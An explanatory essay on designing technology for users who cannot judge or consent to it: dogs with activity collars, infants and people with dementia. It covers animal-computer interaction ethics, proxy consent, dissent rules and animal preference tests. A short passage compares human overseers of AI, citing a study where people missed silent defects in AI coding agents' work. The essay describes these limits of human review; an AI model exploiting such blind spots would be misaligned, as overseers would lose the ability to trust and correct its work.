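# Designing systems for users who cannot evaluate or consent to them

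## Users who cannot judge a system or agree to it

User-centred design means building a product around the people who will use it, and designers learn what those people need mostly by asking them. But animals, infants and people with severe cognitive impairment live with technology that others chose for them, and they cannot say how well it serves them or give informed consent to it. Researchers in medicine and in animal-computer interaction (ACI), the field that designs and studies technology for and with animals, have developed ways to learn what such users want, how they feel and when they refuse. People who supervise artificial intelligence (AI) face a related difficulty when they must approve work they cannot judge, although they can speak, refuse and seek help.

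### What a dog cannot do about its collar

An activity collar for dogs records movement with an accelerometer, and the owner reads the results in a phone app. In *Estimated activity levels in dogs at population scale* (2025), O'Rourke, Haydock and colleagues analysed more than 8.7 million days of data from 28,562 dogs wearing one brand of collar, Whistle. The devices measured acceleration three times a second along three axes, and software converted the readings into minutes of medium-to-high activity per day. The dogs averaged 51 minutes, well below earlier estimates, which came largely from owners' reports. It was the owners, not the dogs, who consented to research on the data and could opt out.

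A designer can usually find out whether a product suits its wearer by holding interviews, running usability tests, reading complaints and counting the people who stop using it. With a dog's activity tracker, interviews reach only the owner. *Happy dogs and happy owners* (2018) is a user study of these trackers based on interviews with seven Finnish owners and an online questionnaire answered by 35 people. The tracker had prompted owners to spend more time with the dog and watch its behaviour more closely, and owners who saw their dog as happy were happier themselves. The study is decent evidence about owners, but they could only guess whether the dog minded wearing the tracker.

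In a usability test, the designer watches where someone gets stuck on a task. A dog has no task to attempt with an activity collar, so the designer can only observe its behaviour, which is easy to misread. Lawson, Kirman and Linehan (2016), in *Power, participation, and the Dog Internet*, warn that people who see an animal with a device readily conclude that it likes the device or is curious about it. They argue that the animal is more likely repeating behaviour that has earned it food, attention or approval before.

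A dog might show that its collar is uncomfortable by scratching or shaking. The Whistle software leaves both out of the activity count because they use too little energy. O'Rourke and colleagues also removed every day with fewer than 10 or more than 600 active minutes, 21% of the records, as probably inaccurate. One possible cause they listed was a dog resting after injury or illness. Both decisions are sensible in a study of exercise, but they exclude the most likely signs of discomfort, and some of the sick days, from the published average.

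The dog also cannot stop using the product. An owner who dislikes the collar takes it off or sends it back, and the manufacturer notices. The dog's dislike has an effect only if the owner sees it. Cows can decline to use automatic milking machines, but Clara Mancini (2016), in *Animal-Computer Interaction*, mentions farmers who cull cows that do not engage with them.

Owners may not be sceptical enough of the device to make up for all this. When Lawson and colleagues did research with pet owners and animal behaviour scientists, the owners were quick to trust such devices to judge their pets' health, and many indicated that they would trust them over a qualified vet. The scientists reacted very differently.

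"User" is an odd word for the dog. *Post-Userism* (Baumer and Brubaker, 2017) quotes a software-engineering standard that defines a user as someone who uses a product to perform a specific function and benefits from it in the process. The dog does not use its collar to perform a function, and it may not benefit from wearing one. Eric Baumer uses the term "usee" for someone a system acts on or gathers data about without their knowing agreement. Usees can include people who are able to judge a system and consent to it. Baumer and Brubaker describe how searches for stereotypically African-American names were more likely to bring up advertisements hinting at an arrest record. A job applicant whose name an employer searched for was not using the system and had not been asked for consent. An adult in that position could at least object on finding out, which a dog cannot do. As Lawson and colleagues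 point out, a dog remains a usee even in careful projects where welfare experts work to keep the risks down.

### Two incapacities

The dog cannot evaluate the collar, meaning that it cannot work out, or cannot tell anyone, whether the collar works and benefits the dog. It also cannot consent to the collar, meaning that nothing it does counts as valid permission.

Informed consent is voluntary agreement by a competent person who understands what is proposed and what may follow. Many people can give it without being able to evaluate what they get. A surgical patient can understand the risks of an operation and agree to it without being able to judge the surgeon's technique. A six-year-old, by contrast, can report that a hearing aid whistles and pinches but has no legal power to consent to wearing it. A dog can evaluate a tracking collar a little, because it can feel the collar rub, but it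 cannot know that a company stores its movements.

A user's inability to judge a system and inability to agree to it need different remedies. A dog's owner can sign to give permission, but the signature doesn't show whether the device rubs. A perfect measure of the dog's comfort would show that, but it wouldn't settle who may decide what happens to the data. Designers who confuse the two problems tend to treat the signature as if it solved both.

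Judging a system and consenting to it both require understanding, which competent adults can also lack. Mancini cites an argument by Luger and Rodden (2013) that people cannot give informed consent to computing systems that run in the background of daily life. Such systems carry data so far from the setting in which people gave it that users cannot grasp the consequences of their interactions. On that view, the incapacity comes partly from the system's design, and a clearer design would reduce it for these adults, but not for animals such as dogs, which cannot understand data retention however it is explained.

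People who cannot give legally valid consent can still agree (assent) or refuse (dissent). A young child who becomes upset during a study is dissenting, and Mancini notes that researchers who work with such participants consider it critical to watch for these signs and respond. The formal decision falls to a proxy, a person or system that reports or decides on another's behalf. A proxy can apply substituted judgement, which means deciding as the person would have decided, or best interests, which means deciding by what would be good for them, whatever they might have chosen. A proxy for someone with advanced dementia can use substituted judgement because that person has a lifetime of opinions to draw on. An infant or a dog has never held a view on medical research or location tracking, so its proxy can use only best interests. ACI researchers combine the proxy's permission (mediated consent)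 with the animal's own continuing choice to take part (contingent consent).

The table compares three such groups with the human overseers of AI. Each row describes a typical case, but cases within a row vary widely. For example, octopuses differ greatly from dogs, and a person with dementia may be able to follow a conversation in the morning but not by evening.

| Group | Can sense | Can express | Can understand | Can refuse |
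|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Comfort, pain and much that humans miss, such as faint smells | Posture, movement, calls, choices | What tends to follow from their own actions; not purposes or data | By leaving or not engaging, if the setting allows it |
| Infants | Pain, hunger, touch, familiar people | Crying, facial movement, gaze | Almost nothing of what a device is for | By turning away or crying; they cannot leave |
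| People with advanced dementia | Pain, comfort, the tone of those around them | Expression, gesture, sometimes words | Little of an explanation, and not reliably | By pushing away or resisting, which carers may take for a symptom |
| Human overseers of AI | The output and any visible failure; not a hidden defect | Anything, in words | The task, their role and the general risks; not whether this result is right | By withholding approval, stopping the system or calling for help, if they have the authority |

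The overseer can consent to a system but fails to judge its work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent, a program that plans, writes and changes code by itself. The agent produced correct code, code with an obvious failure, or code with a silent defect that the available checks did not catch. Participants readily identified the faulty work when something visibly failed, but they often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Nothing had impaired their ability to speak or consent, and they could have rejected the code, but they saw no reason to.

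*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch AI agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, so reviewing them more carefully may not be enough. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks whose results they cannot judge unaided.

The last cell of the table also depends on the job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what overseers need before they can intervene: authority, relevant skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination where several people share the duty. An overseer without permission to halt the system can object to it but cannot refuse it.

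### The missing ground truth

Ground truth is the correct answer against which a measure or a judge can be checked. Research on human pain usually uses self-report in its place. Patients say how much it hurts, and researchers judge a new pain scale by how well it matches those reports. Self-report is imperfect because people exaggerate and conceal pain, but animals cannot provide it at all. *Going Deeper than Tracking* (Broomé, Feighelstein and colleagues, 2022) reviewed twenty studies that used computer vision to analyse pain and emotion in animals, and named the lack of any verbal basis for ground truth as perhaps the most crucial difficulty.

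Animals cannot say whether they are in pain, so researchers label footage of them in one of two ways. They can create or use a situation that is expected to cause pain, such as recovery from surgery, and label all the footage from that period as pain. This assumes that each animal was hurting then and not at other times. Or they can ask experts to rate what they see, but software trained on those ratings may match the experts nearly every time and still repeat their mistakes. Broomé and colleagues point out that even when raters agree about a behaviour, their agreement does not show that the behaviour measures a given emotion. Pain in horses comes with some emotional stress, and stress without pain can look like the early stages of pain, so a system could sort the footage well while detecting fear part of the time.

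Every method of measuring how a system affects these users has the same central problem, which is that nobody can directly observe what it is meant to measure. An animal's choice between two rooms, a carer's opinion and a score for facial tension are all only indicators. To know how often an indicator is wrong, researchers need cases where the right answer is known. Without such cases, they can only compare indicators with one another, and two indicators with the same bias will agree even when both are wrong.

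Errors can last a long time when the people they affect cannot contradict them. As late as the 1980s, according to Broomé and colleagues, it was commonly assumed that newborns did not feel pain as adults do, and surgeons often operated on them without anaesthesia.

Researchers disagree about how bad the problem is. Lawson and colleagues write that there is no evidence that the thoughts and feelings people read into animals exist, or that humans could interpret them reliably if they did. Broomé and colleagues, by contrast, take it as widely accepted that animals suffer and also have positive emotions. The first position goes too far as a general claim, certainly for pain in mammals, but it is a sound warning against deciding that a dog "likes" its gadget. Mancini favours avoiding the dispute by using the animal welfare scientist Marian Stamp Dawkins's definition of welfare, which is that an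 animal is healthy and has what it wants. A vet can check whether the animal is healthy and an experimenter can test what it wants, without either having to settle whether it is conscious. The drawback is that this replaces the question of how the animal feels with the question of what it will choose.

People can sometimes check their judgments of an AI's work more easily than their judgments of a dog's feelings. Dissanayake and colleagues chose programming partly because anyone can test objectively whether code is correct. They knew which tasks contained a defect, so they could count the misses and show that the confidence was misplaced. Researchers cannot run the same test with dogs, because they cannot give a dog a known feeling and see who detects it. Outside the laboratory, people may also discover an AI's errors later, when the program crashes or, as one interviewee recalled, when an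 article the AI had cited turns out not to exist.

### Animal-computer interaction since 2011

ACI began as a discipline with a manifesto that Mancini published in 2011. Animals had been operating machines for decades by then. The psychologist B. F. Skinner's experimental chambers, in which a rat or pigeon worked a lever for food, date from the early 1930s, and dairy farms began using automatic milking in the early 1990s. But computer scientists had hardly studied any of this, and the animal's perspective had seldom shaped the designs. Mancini proposed that the field should improve animals' lives, support them in the work that humans give them, and foster relations between humans and animals. Under her principles, which apply directly to the collar, researchers should involve a species only if the work benefits it or is otherwise relevant to it, let every participant withdraw at any time,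 and obtain consent from whoever is legally responsible for the animal.

The strongest objection came from within the field. Lawson and colleagues argue that real participation in design requires arguing, speculating and raising new concerns, all of which need language, so a process led by humans will always put animals at a disadvantage. Letting the animal choose among ready-made options does not fix this, because the designers have already decided to build something and need only the version that causes the least trouble. Mancini's partial answer is that the choices must include not engaging at all, which lets the animal refuse to take part but still gives it no say in what gets built.

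The field has grown a good deal since. A collection edited by French (2025), in *Animal-computer interaction*, covers mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians, in the wild, on farms and in zoos. The thirteenth international conference met in Brugg-Windisch, Switzerland, from 2 to 5 December 2026. It was the first held in continental Europe, and Mancini was one of its two programme chairs. Reports of the meeting on the blog that carries *An Animal–Machine Interaction Perspective* describe a workshop on applying animal-centred principles in research ethics review, and a keynote in which the philosopher Arianna Ferrari used robotic milking to show how a technology can improve welfare while leaving basic ethical assumptions unquestioned. One topic that the ACI International Conference (2026) suggested to authors was how to do research when companies release animal technology faster than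 academics can think about it.

Evidence about these users comes from several sources. Experimenters offer animals and infants a choice and see what they take (a preference test), or make something harder to get and measure how hard they will still work for it (a demand test). Engineers build devices that animals operate themselves, and trainers teach animals signals that may express a request or a refusal. Vets and clinicians score pain from faces, movement and physiology. Where a person can still answer, researchers compare their answers with those of a proxy, someone who answers for them. Systems in daily use on farms, in nurseries and in dementia care provide further evidence, as do AI oversight experiments that test what helps people check work they cannot judge alone.

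## What can count as consent without understanding

An animal's human representatives can foresee a study's possible consequences, but they cannot feel what the animal feels during it. Mancini therefore requires both the representatives' permission (mediated consent) and the animal's continuing willingness (contingent consent), and sets conditions for each.

### Who decides, and in what setting

Mancini lists five requirements for mediated consent. The people who give it must understand the immediate and wider effects of the procedure on the animal's welfare, and must have a personal interest in putting that welfare first. They must also know the individual animal's habits and circumstances, have relevant welfare expertise, and hold the legal authority to decide. One person may meet all five requirements, but often it takes several people. For example, a carer might notice that a dog has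 stopped sleeping in its usual place by the door, but need a welfare expert to explain what that may mean. An independent review body should then check that all five requirements are met.

An owner who agrees to research on data from a dog's activity collar has the legal authority to do so and usually knows the dog well. But most owners are not welfare experts, few can foresee what a company will do with the data, and their interests can differ from the dog's. Mancini and Nannoni (2022), in *Relevance, Impartiality, Welfare and Consent*, point out that owners' consent to veterinary treatment, especially on farms, historically served mainly to protect the animal's economic value. Owners now consent largely for emotional and moral reasons, which can also mislead them. The owner's signature alone may therefore meet only two of the five requirements. Researchers cannot count on a review body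 to supply the rest. Szydlowski, Hooper and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethics of Privacy and Consent in Anthrozoological Investigations*, argue that ethics boards often overlook animals or exclude them from consideration entirely.

An animal's behaviour can count as contingent consent only if the setting meets three conditions. The animal must be able to assess the situation, for instance by exploring the room and equipment before the procedure and at intervals during it. It must have relevant alternatives, such as two ways of operating an interface, or a choice between food and play as a reward. And it must be able to leave or hold back, so the setting needs escape routes or a corner to rest in. Mancini draws here on Ritvo and Allison (2014), who recommend procedures that the participant controls. In the simplest version, the animal chooses whether to meet a stimulus. In a more complex version,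 it chooses among several stimuli and decides how long each lasts.

Each condition helps prevent a different misreading of an animal's behavior. A horse that walks calmly onto an unfamiliar platform may not know yet that the platform moves. A rat that presses the only lever in its cage may just be hungry, and a cat lying still in a carrier may have given up trying to get out. A dog that wears a collar quietly may have sniffed it beforehand, but it cannot choose another device or take this one off, so by this standard its behavior is very weak evidence of consent.

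Researchers also have to keep watching the animal during a session, because a noise or a new person can change its willingness, and they must be ready to adjust or suspend the procedure. Taking part on one day does not count as consent for the next.

### Four principles, five points each

Most animal research follows the "3Rs", which Russell and Burch proposed in 1959: replace animals with other methods where possible, reduce the number used, and refine procedures so animals suffer less. The European Union made them a firm legal requirement in 2010. A committee can still approve a harmful study if it expects the benefits to justify the harm, and the framework does not explicitly provide for an animal to refuse. Mancini and Nannoni would keep the 3Rs and add four principles.

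The principle of relevance tightens a rule from Mancini's manifesto by requiring that the work directly concern and benefit the animals that take part, not just their species. This is partly for practical reasons, since mice would be poor testers of a touchscreen meant for macaques. Under the principle of impartiality, animals are protected because they take part in the research, whatever their species, and researchers should aim to give them the same protection as human participants. Researchers will find this hard because the law treats species differently. In Britain, it protects red squirrels but treats the similar grey squirrels as vermin. The welfare principle puts the individual's interests ahead of those of science and society, even after the study ends, when researchers should, wherever possible, rehome animals rather than kill them. The principle of consent requires both mediated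 and contingent consent.

A study gets one to five points on each principle. The table paraphrases the top, middle and bottom of the scale in Nannoni and Mancini's *Toward an integrated ethical review process* (2024).

| Score | Relevance | Impartiality | Welfare | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Directly relevant and highly beneficial to those taking part | Highest consideration, whatever the animal's capacities | The procedure improves welfare | The animal chooses whether and how to engage |
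| 3 | Some relevance; benefits only indirect and in future | Some consideration, but notably less than for more capable animals | Minor negative effect | Limited ability to choose |
| 1 | No relevance or benefit, even indirectly | Little or no consideration | Severe negative effect | No way to dissent or withdraw |

Mancini and Nannoni applied the scale to three published studies. In the first, a pet dog called Zena learned to use prototype controls for opening doors and switching on lights. The controls were designed for assistance dogs, and Zena was not going to become one. She trained on four days over two weeks, in a familiar place, in sessions of up to five minutes with long breaks between them. Water, bedding and toys stayed within reach, and she got treats on top of her normal food, so she did not have to work to eat. She could end a session by walking away, and the researchers ended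 it if she panted lightly, looked away, sniffed the ground or got distracted.

Mancini and Nannoni rate this study high or very high overall. Its weak point is relevance, because the controls were made for other dogs and brought Zena no immediate benefit. Mancini and Nannoni say working with assistance dogs would have been better, but they credit the study because such controls might one day be sold and let any dog, including Zena, operate things at home. That benefit seems slight, but the risk to her was negligible and she could leave whenever she liked.

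The second study tested a health monitor for dairy cows. Each halter held an oil-filled tube across the bridge of the nose, with a pressure sensor for jaw movements, a data logger over one cheek and a battery over the other. A separate device around the foot recorded motion. Data on feeding and rumination came from 12 cows over 14 days, data on drinking from five cows over 22 days, and data on movement from two cows over three days. The published account gives no sign that a cow could refuse the halter or leave the study if it bothered her, and it does not discuss how the cows reacted to wearing the halter.

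The study does poorly on consent, but Mancini and Nannoni let its high relevance partly make up for that. The monitor was meant to protect dairy cows' health, and they reason that the cows in the trial must have benefited too. This is doubtful, because researchers run a validation study to find out whether a monitor works, and a cow benefits only if the readings are right and somebody acts on them.

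Mancini and Nannoni's third case is a test of three commercial pesticides on mice. The researchers dosed nine mice through a tube into the stomach, each with a different combination of pesticide and dose, and watched them for five days instead of the usual 24 hours. The mice on the highest doses died within 1.5 to 12.5 hours. Another took 26 hours to die, and the survivors lost a good deal of weight. The study offered the mice no benefit and no way to refuse, and it did them severe harm. Mancini and Nannoni conclude that such a study cannot count as humane from the animals' point of view, and that people should respond to a low score by looking for methods that don't use animals.

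The scale gives sensible answers at the extremes but is less reliable in the middle, as a later worked example shows. Nannoni and Mancini imagined a study of stress in pigs, in which researchers raise one group in standard conditions and another in better ones, mix them with unfamiliar pigs, drive them around for two hours and take blood samples. This study scored 10 or 11 points out of 20, with a 1 for consent. In a revised version, the researchers dropped the mixing, replaced the special journey with the pigs' ordinary trip to slaughter, and used rewards to train the pigs to cooperate with blood sampling. The consent score rose to 3 and the total to 14, the pass mark Nannoni and Mancini had suggested "for the sake of argument".

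Because the pass mark applies to the total, a study with full marks for relevance, impartiality and welfare would pass with 16 points even if the animals had no way to refuse, so consent is not required. The scores also depend heavily on the scorer. The original pig study got a 1 for consent, although its researchers had promised to stop sampling if a pig showed distress, which is close to the published example of a 2. Mancini and Nannoni admit that people may interpret such a general framework very differently, and they suggest writing separate criteria for each species.

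### Choosing among other people's options

Zena could choose between prototypes and could walk off, but she had no part in the decision that dogs should switch on lights. Lawson and colleagues object to letting animals choose among ready-made options mainly for this reason. They compare such tests to a kind of consultation that critics of design for humans dismiss as marketing. Asking people which version they prefer makes them look responsible for the result and leaves them less able to object to it later. Similarly, an advertisement could present a dog's apparent choice of a blue collar over a red one as evidence that the dog wanted a collar.

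Their warning that people mistake learned behaviour for liking also applies to these choices. Lawson and colleagues add that technology made truly on dogs' terms might make no sense to humans. They imagine an interface that works by producing and identifying smells, and people using it could not know what the dog had understood or sent.

Both complaints apply to Zena's study. She pushed the controls because the researchers rewarded her for it, so her pushing is poor evidence that she liked the controls. Leaving would be better evidence that she disliked them, because the treats gave her a reason to stay. Whenever people reward an animal for taking part, its refusal is better evidence of its preferences than its participation.

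In *The emerging nature of participation in multispecies interaction design*, Mancini and Lehtonen (2018) offer one reply from within ACI, based on the work with Zena. What she did with the prototypes informed their framework for participatory design across species and gave them further requirements for dog-friendly controls. If designers work in rounds and change each version in response to how the animal used the last one, the options are fixed for only one round at a time. This answers only part of the objection, because the dog has some influence over how a control looks and feels but none over whether anyone should be building controls.

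Ruge and Mancini (2022), in *An Ethics Toolkit to Support Animal-Centered Research and Design*, describe guidelines by Hirskyj-Douglas and Read under which researchers give dogs complete autonomy and preferably do not train them to use the technology. Untaught behaviour is easier to trust, but the rule would have excluded the study with Zena and would be hard to apply to assistance dogs, whose work depends on training. Ruge and Mancini also cite Grillaert and Camenzind, who suggest that people draw on animal welfare science and on their own experience of being harmed by technology to judge what might harm an animal. Designers may find risks this way that they would otherwise miss, but they cannot learn what the animal wants.

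Some critics inside the field go further than Lawson and colleagues. In *Animal-centered design needs dignity*, Van der Linden (2022) complains that researchers call their work "animal-centered" without defining the term. He argues that welfare is a human value that people attribute to animals, and that this is the kind of speaking for animals the field wants to avoid. He proposes dignity instead and points to the Swiss Animal Welfare Act, which protects an animal's inherent worth and counts humiliation and major interference with its appearance as strains on the animal. His proposal seems open to the same criticism, because humans chose the value of dignity too. The Swiss law also accepts a strain if "overriding interests" justify it, and humans weigh those interests.

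In *Politicising Animal-Computer Interaction*, Mancini, Hirsch-Matsioulas and Metcalfe (2022) largely accept the point about power. They note that researchers who want to put the animal first still work inside economic systems that do not, and they propose that the field engage with politics. The imaginary pig study shows why, since it reached a "satisfactory" score partly by using a trip to the slaughterhouse that would have happened anyway.

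Although taking part in design may well require language, a user can refuse a design without it. A dog can walk away from a machine, for example, though whether people should let it leave is a separate question.

### When a refusal should bind

Johnson (2023), in *A New Strategy for Animal Research*, distinguishes assent, acquiescence and dissent. Assent is agreement based on at least some understanding of what will happen. Acquiescence is cooperation without objection and requires no such understanding. Dissent does not require the subject to know what the research is for. On these definitions, much of what researchers call an animal's consent is acquiescence. Scientists at Emory University scanned the brains of unrestrained pet dogs that could leave the scanner at will, and described the dogs as assenting because they showed no sign of unwillingness. Johnson thinks "acquiescence" is more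 accurate. Farm Sanctuary's *Research with Farm Animals in Sanctuary Settings* (2022) uses a stronger word. It bars research from proceeding without the participant's "consent", which staff judge from voluntary participation and body language.

Philosophers agree more about what animals can express than about what follows from it. In *Is There a Role for Assent or Dissent in Animal Research?*, Kantin and Wendler (2015) give two reasons to respect an animal's refusal. The first is welfare, since an animal that resists is probably having a bad time. This reason applies to every research animal, but it supports only considering the refusal and sometimes respecting it. The second is agency, the value to an individual of controlling the course of its own life. They think this applies at least to chimpanzees, so researchers have an additional reason to respect a chimpanzee's refusal and should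 seek its assent when they can. According to *What Would Miffy Do?* (2024), Kantin and Wendler don't treat even this kind of refusal as absolute, because being able to make other choices and live in peace can compensate such an animal for small infringements.

Andrew Fenton gives refusal more force. In the abstract of a talk at Dalhousie University (2016), he starts from recent work on the ethics of research with children, which holds that a child's dissent can end the child's part in a study that offers no benefit, even if the child is too young to assent. Fenton extends this idea to animals. He also thinks that training with rewards can give an animal a kind of understanding of a procedure, so that it makes sense to talk about consent.

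Richard Healey and Angie Pepper disagree with him about consent. Consenting means waiving a right, and according to *Interdisciplinary Animal Research Ethics* (2024), they think animals cannot form the complex intentions this requires. But Healey and Pepper accept that animals can express their will by assenting and dissenting. Someone who holds this view could consistently let a dog's refusal stop a study while denying that its wagging tail could permit a harmful one.

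The two sides also disagree about training. Laboratories teach macaques and chimpanzees to hold out an arm for a blood sample in return for a reward. The animals are less stressed, nobody has to hold them down, and the data are better. Arnason (2020), in *The Emergence and Development of Animal Research Ethics*, considers this a lower standard than assent, because the animal need not understand anything, and records the objection that it is "mere manipulation". Johnson worries that a trained animal may stop protesting while whatever it would have protested about continues. She compares the training with Temple Grandin's redesign of abattoirs, which reduced cattle's fear on the way to slaughter but also made it easier for the industry to carry on. Even so, a calm blood sample is better for a macaque than a forced one, though it is a mistake to record the outstretched arm as permission.

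Regulators of human research have faced the same problem for longer. US federal regulations on research with children require a parent's permission and, where the ethics board judges the children capable of it, their assent. Assent means positive agreement, not just a failure to object. But the regulations have no separate rule on dissent. If the board decides that the children are too young to be consulted, a baby's crying has no effect under the assent rule, though a parent can still withdraw the baby from the study. Fenton's version would require researchers to respect dissent in such cases too.

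The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, lets people who cannot consent to research still object to it. Its research provisions cover people aged 16 and over who lack the capacity to consent, except in clinical trials of medicines, which have their own regulations. The researcher must ask a carer or another suitable person what the participant would probably have wanted, though relatives do not always judge this correctly. Researchers also may not do anything to which the participant appears to object. Signs of resistance count as an objection, even if the participant does not understand the study.

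Under the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known statement of ethics for medical research on humans, researchers must seek assent from anyone who can assent but cannot consent, in addition to the consent of a legal representative, and they should respect dissent. The Declaration, last revised in October 2024, is not itself law.

| Rule | What counts as a refusal | When others may override it |
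|---|---|---|
| US regulations on research with children | A child able to assent does not agree | When the study offers an important direct benefit that is available only in research, or when the board waives assent on the grounds that would allow it to waive an adult's consent |
| Mental Capacity Act 2005 (research) | Any apparent objection, including resistance | To protect the person from harm, or to reduce or prevent pain or discomfort; after withdrawal, treatment may continue if stopping it would seriously endanger the person's health |
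| Declaration of Helsinki (2024) | Dissent by someone who cannot consent | It lists no exception, but the wording is "should", not "must" |
| EU directive on animal research (2010) | No provision for refusal | Researchers may proceed as the approved protocol allows |

Most of the exceptions in the human rules serve the person who is refusing. A child who refuses an experimental drug may have to take it because nothing else will treat the illness. In animal research, people usually override a refusal for someone else's benefit. Mancini and Nannoni mention that researchers generally take blood from farm animals whether or not the animals resist, on the grounds that the discomfort is slight and brief. Under the Mental Capacity Act, that reasoning would not allow a researcher to take blood purely for a study from a woman with dementia who keeps pulling her arm away.

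Johnson accepts that applying the human standard to animals would end much current research. Toxicology is an example, since any animal given a poison is likely to object before long. She thinks science would lose less than it seems, because fear and stress distort results. In rodents, for instance, stress raises cortisol and dampens responses to pain. Her argument holds for many experiments but not all, since a study of stress needs stressed animals and some results from unwilling animals are sound. The case for treating an animal's refusal as binding therefore has to rest mainly on what researchers owe the animal, and it is strongest when the study doesn't benefit that animal.

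These rules all apply to research, but most technology reaches people and animals in other ways. Someone who buys a collar for a dog does not need anyone's permission. When a care home fits a tracking device to a resident with dementia as part of ordinary care, the staff follow a different part of the Mental Capacity Act. They must act in the resident's best interests and consider the resident's present wishes and feelings, but an objection does not automatically stop them. Any restraint must be proportionate, and staff must reasonably believe that it is necessary to prevent harm to the resident.

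### Recognising a refusal

A rule about refusals helps only if someone notices the refusal. Johnson points out that an animal that pulls away may not be objecting to the research. It may be tired or hungry, or it may dislike the researcher. Other animals object in ways that are easy to miss. A frightened prey animal may freeze, which can look like calm, while a predator under the same stress may become aggressive. Individuals also differ, so the observer has to know the particular animal.

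Ruge and Mancini tested door controls with assistance dogs. At the standard height of 75 centimetres, most of the dogs had to stand on their hind legs to push the control with their nose. Ruge and Mancini expected lower controls to be easier and less frustrating, but even with these, some dogs sat or lay down, whined softly and looked away. The researcher had a good knowledge of dogs and knew that some frustration is normal while they learn. She still could not tell whether this behaviour was part of ordinary learning or a reason to stop, or whether lowering the controls had made the task harder in some other way.

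Looking away was one of the signs that ended a session for Zena, but when the assistance dogs looked away, the researcher faced a dilemma. Part of the difference is that Zena's team had decided beforehand that any sign of disengagement was enough to stop, so nobody had to work out what it meant. That policy will stop some sessions when the dog is only bored, which matters little when a session lasts five minutes and nothing depends on finishing it. The policy is much harder to follow in a home where a disabled person needs the dog to open the door.

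In Ruge and Mancini's next study, dogs in three such homes used a pair of light controls for a week. The dogs soon damaged the prototypes, and with two controls, their usual command, "nudge", did not specify which one to press. The researcher had to advise the owners remotely. Ruge and Mancini's toolkit for such situations is a set of questions about a team's own values and limits, which the team answers in advance. Answering them should make decisions more consistent, but it does not help the team interpret a dog's whine.

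Even a clear and willing "yes" doesn't show that the animal understood what was at stake. Researchers often give drugs to mice through a tube down the throat, and the mice struggle. Johnson recommends an edible gel instead, which is plainly better for the mouse because it avoids the struggle and the risk of a torn oesophagus. But the mouse will eat the gel just as willingly if the drug is poisonous, so the procedure looks more voluntary even though the mouse is no better informed about the danger. An animal may also fight off an injection that would relieve its pain.

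Mancini and Nannoni propose making threats physically apparent wherever possible, so that the animal can judge them for itself. This could work for a steep ramp or a noisy machine, but it cannot work for a slow poison or a database of the animal's movements. In those cases, the people who give mediated consent have to judge the risk alone, and the animal's willingness is no evidence that they have judged it correctly.

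## Laboratory choice tests with animals and infants

When an animal walks out of a session, researchers learn only that it did not want to stay. To find out what it would have preferred, they usually run a preference test and record which option the animal goes to first, spends longest with or consumes most of. Psychologists use the same logic with babies, but record where they look or how they suck, because babies cannot walk to what they want.

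### What the hens chose

In the 1970s, Marian Dawkins wanted to know whether hens suffered in battery cages, the small wire cages used on commercial egg farms. She could not measure suffering directly, so she let hens choose where to be. *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (Dawkins, 1977) reports that hens free to move between a battery cage and a larger indoor pen showed no preference, which surprised her. Hens clearly preferred an outdoor run to a battery cage, but those that had lived in cages did so only after they got used to the run.

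Dawkins (1978) then tested the features of a cage separately in *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage*, and found that hens preferred large cages to small ones and grass floors to wire. They chose a small cage with grass over a larger one with wire. But in an early study of the same two features, summarised in Faunalytics' *Letting Chickens Be Chickens*, 3 of the 16 birds preferred wire. In a later experiment, described in *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens* (Dawkins, 1981), hens squeezed into cages where they could hardly turn round because those cages had litter, the loose material in which hens scratch and bathe.

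These results suggested that farmers could improve cages a good deal without making them much bigger. The hens still preferred large cages when the floor was the same, so the results did not show that small cages were acceptable. The tests also ranked the hens' preferences without measuring how strong they were. A hen that picks grass over wire every time may find wire unbearable, or may barely mind it. She will also end up in one of the two cages even if both are bad, so her choice does not show that the cage is good.

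Researchers can learn more from simple choices by combining many of them. Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, test every possible pair in a set of options. For *n* options there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five drinks need 10 comparisons and seven pictures need 21. They use the results to calculate a "worth value" for each option, which reflects how likely it is to win a comparison, and the values in a set add up to 1. They also measure how often choices run in a circle (A over B, B over C, but C over A) and how far individuals disagree with the group's ranking. They applied the method to macaques and mice choosing between drinks, and to people choosing between pictures that others had already rated. They could compare the new scale with those ratings, which they could not get for the animals.

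Worth values show how reliably one option beats another, but an option can win nearly every time by being only slightly better. A tie is also hard to interpret. Pfefferle and colleagues describe mice that had strongly preferred almond milk to apple juice in earlier tests. In a T-maze, a corridor that splits into two branches with an option at the end of each, the same mice visited both branches equally often and hardly drank anything. They probably still preferred almond milk, but the maze was a poor way to measure that preference.

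### Making the animal pay

In a demand test, the price of a resource might be a number of lever presses or the weight of a door. To describe how consumption changes as the price rises, researchers borrow a measure from economics called elasticity, which is the change in the logarithm of consumption divided by the change in the logarithm of price:

elasticity = (log Q₂ − log Q₁) ÷ (log P₂ − log P₁)

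Q₁ and Q₂ are the amounts consumed at the old price P₁ and the new price P₂. Suppose an animal must press a lever 10 times to enter either a nest or a room with a toy, and it visits each 50 times a week. The experimenter then doubles the price to 20 presses.

| Resource | Visits at 10 presses | Visits at 20 presses | Total presses, before and after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nest | 50 | 45 | 500, then 900 | log(45/50) ÷ log 2 ≈ −0.15 |
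| Toy | 50 | 20 | 500, then 400 | log(20/50) ÷ log 2 ≈ −1.32 |

The two resources looked equally popular before the effort required for access increased. After the increase, the animal works almost twice as hard to keep its nest and largely gives up the toy. At an elasticity of exactly −1, total effort would stay the same, and some researchers use that value to separate necessities (between 0 and −1) from luxuries (beyond −1).

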